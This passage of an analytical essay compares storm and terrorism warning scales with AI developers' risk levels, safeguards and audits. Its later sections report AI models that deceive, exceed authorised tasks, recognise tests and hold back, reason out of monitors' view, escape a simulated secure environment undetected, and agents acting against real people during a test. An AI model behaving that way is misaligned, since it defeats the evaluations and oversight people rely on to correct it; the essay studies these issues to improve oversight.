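Staging can make warnings useful to people who would otherwise ignore them. Suppose forecasters can measure a hazard again before it arrives, as they can with a coronal mass ejection but not with a flare. The user who would lose only 5 takes a preparatory step costing 0.1 after each of the 2,360 early notices, for a total of 236. Later measurements rule out 2,000 of them, and the user protects fully on the other 360 days. Including the 90 lost to the 18 misses, the total is 686, compared with 1,270 for doing nothing and 2,450 for protecting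 fully after every early notice.

The saving depends on ending false alarms promptly. An agency can cancel a notice when new measurements rule out the event, or give it an expiry time. For example, the warning before the January 2026 storm covered only 40 minutes. If a notice has no end date, users must decide for themselves when it is safe to stop taking precautions, and they may keep paying for protection or learn to disregard the notice.

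Stating a probability also helps. In Bolton and Katok's game, students chose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Some saw the probability of the loss, others saw only a recommendation, and others saw both. Probabilities worked better than recommendations when people needed to depart from the choice they would otherwise have made, as most emergency warnings require, but recommendations worked better when that choice was already the best one. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations, because a recommendation sounds certain and a false alarm makes it look mistaken. Students who saw both got most of the benefits of each.

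A follow-up experiment found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations were calculated could replace the probabilities. If these results carry over to AI, a company that announces "High" should also publish its estimate of the chance that the model has reached that level.

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic accepted the risk of a false alarm in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had anticipated this when it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had started preparing the protections then. Applying them early gave Anthropic time to test and improve them before they became essential.

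The precautions were a fairly small burden for most users. Filters checked conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate questions by mistake. The filters also needed a moderate amount of extra computing. The company adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model. Because a model's weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under these limits.

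OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biological and chemical risks, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). This was OpenAI's first High classification for biology. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. One employee thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the accompanying safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had definitive evidence.

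These may have been false alarms. In the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to predict, AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear help with laboratory tasks. The trial did not test whether either model had crossed its company's threshold. Even if neither had, the decisions could still have been right, because a company has to judge a precaution by the evidence available at the time and by the consequences of both a false alarm and a missed danger.

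Anthropic's 2025 policy required this kind of caution whenever tests were inconclusive, and the safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice have a similar effect. Companies that follow such rules accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

### The cost of shelving a model

Some precautions cost much more than a filter. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

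OpenAI gave up the income from GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, and its customers had to wait. The wait was short because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But OpenAI acknowledged that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Nobody can check whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused serious harm, because OpenAI did not release it. An airline that cancels a polar flight, by contrast, can find out afterwards how strong the radiation storm was.

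The decision shows that a large developer will sometimes make a substantial sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour, not its capabilities.

### Why a very large loss justifies acting on weak evidence

Suppose a model released without safeguards might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and the developer can choose between three responses. The figures are invented. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe at which each response becomes better than the one above it. The filters are compared with doing nothing.

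| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | $50 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| Admit only vetted users | $500 million | 80% | 0.15% |
| Shelve the model | $5 billion | 100% | 2.25% |

Vetting, for instance, costs $450 million more than filters and removes another 30 per cent of the risk. Thirty per cent of $1 trillion is $300 billion, and $450 million is 0.15 per cent of that.

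If the chance of catastrophe were one in 2,000, the developer would be far from having proof that the model was dangerous, but filters would still reduce the expected loss by $250 million at a cost of $50 million. A developer that waited to add filters until catastrophe was more likely than not would be using a cut-off thousands of times too high.

The same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution if the assumed loss is large enough. If the loss were $100 trillion, shelving the model would be worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded about one in 4,400. Few developers could show that a new model was safer than that, so the rule would block nearly every release. The probability is just as hard to establish as the loss, because there is no record of such catastrophes to check it against.

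The calculation should also count the benefits lost by shelving a model, which may include a tool that security teams could use to find flaws. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, shelving removes much less risk. If it removes only 2 percentage points more than vetting does, instead of 20, the cut-off for shelving rises from 2.25 to 22.5 per cent.

The developer and the public may also choose different cut-offs from the same estimates. The developer pays for the safeguards, but other people would bear most of the $1 trillion loss. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of it, each of its cut-offs would be ten times higher. That is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to set the cut-offs, or at least to review them.

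### Alarms that never switch off

A warning is useful only if it changes what people should expect. In Camporeale and Berger's record of the three days after each X-class flare, another flare came on 19.7 per cent of all days and on 20.7 per cent of the days with an alarm at the 5 per cent cut-off. An astronaut who heard the alarm would have learned almost nothing except that there had recently been a flare. Days without an alarm were rare, but the lack of one would have been informative, since only one flare came on those 39 days.

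Permanent protection can still be right. The user who would lose 500 in a flare does best by protecting every day, and a company may decide that all its advanced models need filters against biological weapons. But the filters are then standard, so announcing them again does not warn anyone of a new danger.

OpenAI's High label could lose its value in this way. OpenAI applied the High label in biology to GPT-5's reasoning model, again as a precaution and in almost the same words. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). If every new model carries the same labels, a hospital cannot use them to tell when it needs to do more than it did last year. OpenAI could signal this with a higher level, a published score or a stated probability.

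Precautions also need a way to end. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its 2026 policy instead keeps ASL-3 protections at the lower weapons threshold. On the illustrative cyber scale, a rating such as "C3, C4 not ruled out" could expire after 90 days unless the developer ran new tests and published the result. The stricter safeguards would stay in place until then, which would give the developer a reason to settle the question quickly.

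### Graded responses

A developer that matches its response to the strength of the evidence doesn't have to choose between ignoring a weak warning and shelving a model. It can filter a narrow set of requests first, then limit access, and stop the release only if the danger looks more likely. OpenAI limited access in this way when it released the first Astra model.

Exceptions can further reduce the disruption from false alarms. Anthropic lets some users work without its ASL-3 filters, which would otherwise obstruct legitimate research. But each exception creates a gap that the company has to monitor, and a gap can last a long time, as it did when filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor chats.

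A developer may also choose filters because they cost less than limiting access, even if the evidence already justifies limiting access. It can then say that it has acted on the warning while it goes on selling the model. This would be harder if the developer had published in advance the probability at which it would move to each response, as in the table for the $1 trillion catastrophe.

Graded responses work only if there is time to move from one to the next. A developer can tighten a filter within hours of finding a new form of misuse, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of the model. Protection against theft therefore has to be in place while the evidence of danger is still weak, even though it is among the more expensive safeguards and may prove unnecessary.

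## What happens when people and models respond to the scale

A developer that tightens its safeguards one step at a time has to expect attackers to look for a way round each step. The United States faced similar opponents from 2002 to 2011, when it graded the risk of terrorism on a public five-colour scale. Terrorists could read it, just as criminals could read a public scale for AI.

### Five colours, mostly yellow

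The Homeland Security Advisory System ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). Each colour was supposed to reflect both the probability of an attack and its gravity, but the system defined each level only with an adjective. Yellow meant a "significant" risk of attacks and orange a "high" one.

*Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how officials picked the colour. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered whether intelligence about a plot was credible, corroborated or specific, whether the plot was imminent, how serious the consequences would be, and how vulnerable the likely targets were. The Secretary of Homeland Security then consulted other senior officials, and if they disagreed, the President would decide. No score or cut-off separated the levels,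 and officials called the process "inherently judgmental and subjective".

The colour depended partly on the defences, because vulnerability counted towards it. Officials might raise the level after finding that a threatened target was poorly guarded, and when they considered lowering it, they asked whether the extra security had worked. Kp does not depend on how well a grid operator has prepared, but someone who saw the colour change to orange could not tell whether terrorists had become more active or officials had found a weak spot.

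In the system's first 27 months, to June 2004, the national level was yellow except for five orange periods of between 11 and 31 days. These totalled 98 days, or about 12 per cent of the time. The level had still never fallen to green or blue when DHS announced a review of the system in 2009, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

The review task force thought officials could raise the level but had no system for lowering it, as its co-chair Fran Townsend explained in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Kp falls by itself when the magnetic field calms, but an official had to decide to lower the colour level. That official would be blamed if an attack followed, but rarely for keeping the level at yellow for another month.

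### What people did at orange

GAO sent questionnaires about three of the orange periods to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories, and 26 of the agencies and 43 of the states and territories replied. Most of the federal agencies already worked at a high level of security, so at orange they mainly increased what they were already doing, such as patrols. The extra cost ranged from about $190 a day at one agency to $3.7 million a day at another.

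For most agencies, the daily cost of an orange alert fell between spring 2003 and that winter. Some attributed this to continued improvements in their normal security. Using the scale had therefore helped change what an orange alert meant in practice, because an agency that keeps its orange precautions after one alert ends has fewer to add at the next.

Many agencies and states first heard about a change in the threat level from the news. They generally received no details of the threat and no guidance on what to do, and DHS had no written procedure for notifying them of changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists similar complaints, including vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures. *National Terrorism Threat Level*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that a permanently raised level made the public apathetic and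 that people saw little difference between yellow and orange.

The 2009 task force found that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services and other first responders, who used it to adjust their preparations, but poorly for the public. The NOAA scales, too, are most useful to organisations that already have a procedure for each level.

The task force's members were evenly split on whether to keep colours or any other graded levels. They agreed that a graded system would need substantial reform, with three levels instead of five and "guarded" as the normal state. Officials who wanted to keep the level raised would have to justify it. Alerts would name the places or industries at risk and tell people what to do, and the government would explain afterwards what had happened. The task force also wanted written criteria and permanent staff. The system had never had anyone dedicated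 to managing the work in a crisis, according to an extract from the task force's report on the website Security Debrief.

### A replacement that issued no alerts

DHS abandoned the colours in 2011. The new system would issue an alert only when the government had information about a specific or credible threat, and each alert would summarise that threat, according to the White House's *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011). An "elevated" alert meant a credible threat that was general in timing and place, according to DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*. An "imminent" alert meant a credible threat that was specific and about to happen.

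Four years later, DHS had not issued a single alert, although several terrorist attacks had taken place. Officials had considered one in 2015 but decided their information was not specific enough, CBS News (2015) reported. Later that year, shortly after a couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson called the trigger "a pretty high bar", according to FedScoop's *DHS will update terror alert system, to lower bar on warnings*. DHS then added a third type of notice, the bulletin, which it could use without knowing of a specific plot.

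The old system had kept the whole country on alert for years, and the new one missed every attack. Under the cost-loss rule, DHS had moved the cut-off for issuing a warning from one extreme to the other.

### Which faults came from having an adversary

Many of the faults that GAO and the task force found would also have undermined a storm warning. Grid operators would get little from a G4 alert if they first heard about it on television and had no list of actions to take in response.

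| Fault | Main cause | Would it occur with storms? |
|---|---|---|
| People were not told what to do | Vague advice | Yes |
| States heard the news before DHS told them | No written procedure | Yes |
| The level rarely fell | No rule for lowering it, and attackers who can wait | Rarely, because a storm visibly ends |
| Warnings left out details | Terrorists could use them to change targets | No |
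| Officials could not tell a false alarm from a prevented attack | Terrorists may respond to the security | No |

The last fault makes an alert very hard to check. Suppose officials raise the level five times and no attack follows. If all five plots were real and the extra security had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If there were no plots, it would be 100 per cent. Five alerts without an attack are therefore only about three times as likely with no plots as with five real ones, and officials who had been wrong every time could still believe they had prevented five attacks.

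Better advice would have resolved most of the complaints, but not the problems caused by the adversary. The 2011 system was meant to provide clearer, more detailed warnings, but officials found they rarely had enough detail to issue one.

DHS partly got round the problem by using intelligence about particular industries or places to warn the people responsible for security there, without a public announcement. For example, after the orange alert that ended in January 2004, it encouraged chemical plants, nuclear plants and transit systems to stay at a heightened level of security. An AI developer could also tell software makers about a flaw before telling the public, as the illustrative cyber scale requires at C3. But outsiders cannot track the accuracy of warnings that are never made public.

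### Attackers who switch models

Criminals who find one AI model well guarded can switch to another, just as attackers can move on from a defended target. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, described how attackers were getting access to AI. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

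Anyone can download an open model and run it, so its developer cannot block requests or close an account. A reseller passes customers' requests to a company's model without permission, which makes it harder for the company to know who is using the model.

The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The hacking software was easy to detect, so the NCSC's account may leave out quieter attackers with better tools.

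OpenAI released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted, in the month the rise began. A hospital that prepared only for Astra's abilities would have worried about unknown flaws in well-protected software, but the attackers the NCSC described were looking for forgotten passwords and unsecured systems.

The hospital example shows how much a weaker model can matter. The original estimate was that 40 criminal groups using the developer's guarded model would manage one break-in a year, so each group had a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. Suppose an open model is less capable but has no safeguards, and gives each group a 10 per cent chance. If all 40 groups switch to it, the expected number of break-ins rises to four a year, although the guarded model's level has not changed.

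One week after its November post, the NCSC issued a different kind of warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet.

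The November post was about what attackers were doing, and the December post was about what the best models could do. A national scale would need one reading for the strongest model tested and another for the strongest model criminals can readily get. Defenders can prepare in the time between the first model reaching a level and the second reaching it. If a restricted model reaches C3 in January and an open model reaches it in September, software makers have eight months to find and repair flaws. The developer of the restricted model can issue the January alert, but someone else has to test the open model.

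### Models that hold back

Developers also have to consider whether a model's score reflects its full ability. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and some can perform below their ability. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues argued that AI needs more precaution than older industries, partly because AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's current policy does not guarantee that the company will keep meeting its own recommended standard on misalignment, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

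In December 2026, AISI examined the related problem of how well overseers can catch a model when it does something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call this monitorability in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They tested models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers typically use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

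Models' written reasoning now reveals less. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The study also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

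In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated secure environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

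These results show what models can do when researchers ask them to evade a monitor, so we can't infer from them how often models hide their abilities in an ordinary capability test. But even moderate hiding could put a model at the wrong level.

Suppose a model can exploit 60 per cent of recent software flaws, and the alert score is 50 per cent. The model recognises half of its attempts as tests and holds back on those, succeeding only 20 per cent of the time. Its measured score is the average of 60 and 20, or 40 per cent. Testers who suspect an unlucky result might repeat the test on more flaws:

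| Attempts | Measured score | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 19% to 61% |
| 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% to 42% |

More attempts reduce the random error but leave the score 20 points too low. After 20 attempts, the testers would still have to consider a true ability of 60 per cent possible, but after 2,000 they would confidently rule it out.

Testers could correct the score if they knew how often the model had held back and by how much. But if it had recognised only a quarter of the attempts, a measured score of 40 per cent would imply a true ability of 47 per cent, just below the alert score. Testers cannot distinguish this model from the more dangerous one from the score alone.

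Hidden ability can also conceal progress. Suppose the model's predecessor could exploit 50 per cent of the flaws but held back on a quarter of its attempts, and so scored 42.5 per cent. The new model is more capable but scores 2.5 points lower, so a forecaster who extended the trend would expect the next model to be weaker still.

Anthropic's policy anticipates that by the time AI systems reach its AI research threshold, they might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments. The policy therefore recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence as well as the test results.

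### Developers who grade their own models

NOAA gains nothing from a quiet Sun, but for an AI company a higher level can mean expensive safeguards, a later release and fewer customers. The company can also reword a threshold that its models are about to reach.

Commercial pressure does not always push ratings down, because a high rating can advertise a model's power. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards before they had proof that their models needed them. A publicly run scale can also be biased. DHS had no product to sell, but its officials had reason to keep the terror level up. NOAA's storm levels are trustworthy partly because NOAA has no stake in them and partly because the Kp index leaves officials little to decide.

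Few AI companies have promised strong internal checks on their own judgement. Of the 12 companies whose published frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got zero for internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and no other company scored above 25 per cent. These gaps are easier to close than the scientific ones, since banks and other industries have had internal auditors and senior risk executives for decades.

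### Outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information is not enough, because many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the secret evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the models it releases. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but they acknowledge the limits of current practice.

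They propose four levels of assurance, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how dangerous a model is. Level 1 is the best that current audits achieve. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company says. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

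Companies can currently strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Suppose a company's safeguards are weak and each of four auditors would have a 30 per cent chance of approving them. If the company can ask all four and publish only a favourable answer, it has a 76 per cent chance of getting one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent such shopping around. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and people to observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditor.

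An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each finding come with a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

### What the partial remedies leave unsolved

Keeping tests secret prevents a developer from training its model on the questions and the model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is unfamiliar. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the questions are fair, and a secret test gradually becomes less useful as the developer learns from the results.

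Public testers such as AISI do not profit from a model's release, but they depend on developers for early access, and their own tests can go wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. Tighter controls make tests safer but may also make them less like real use, and therefore easier for a model to recognise as tests.

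A wider safety margin can compensate for a limited amount of hidden ability. In the example with software flaws, lowering the alert score from 50 to 40 per cent would catch the model that held back on half its attempts. If the model held back on three-quarters of them, it would score 30 per cent and still not trigger the alert. The lower alert score would also cause a false alarm for a model that really could exploit only 40 per cent of the flaws. Testers need some independent evidence of how much models hold back before they can choose a sensible margin.

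Reports of real incidents avoid some of these problems because they describe what happened outside a test. But they come too late for the first victims, and the number of reports depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents in a year and detects 8, while another has 40 and detects 4. The second company would seem twice as safe, even though it had four times as many incidents.

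Auditors could correct for this by staging harmless incidents and counting how many each company detects. If the second company detected one in ten, the auditors could estimate that its four reports came from about 40 real incidents. This would work well for misuse by people, but a model that recognised the staged incidents might behave differently in the real ones.
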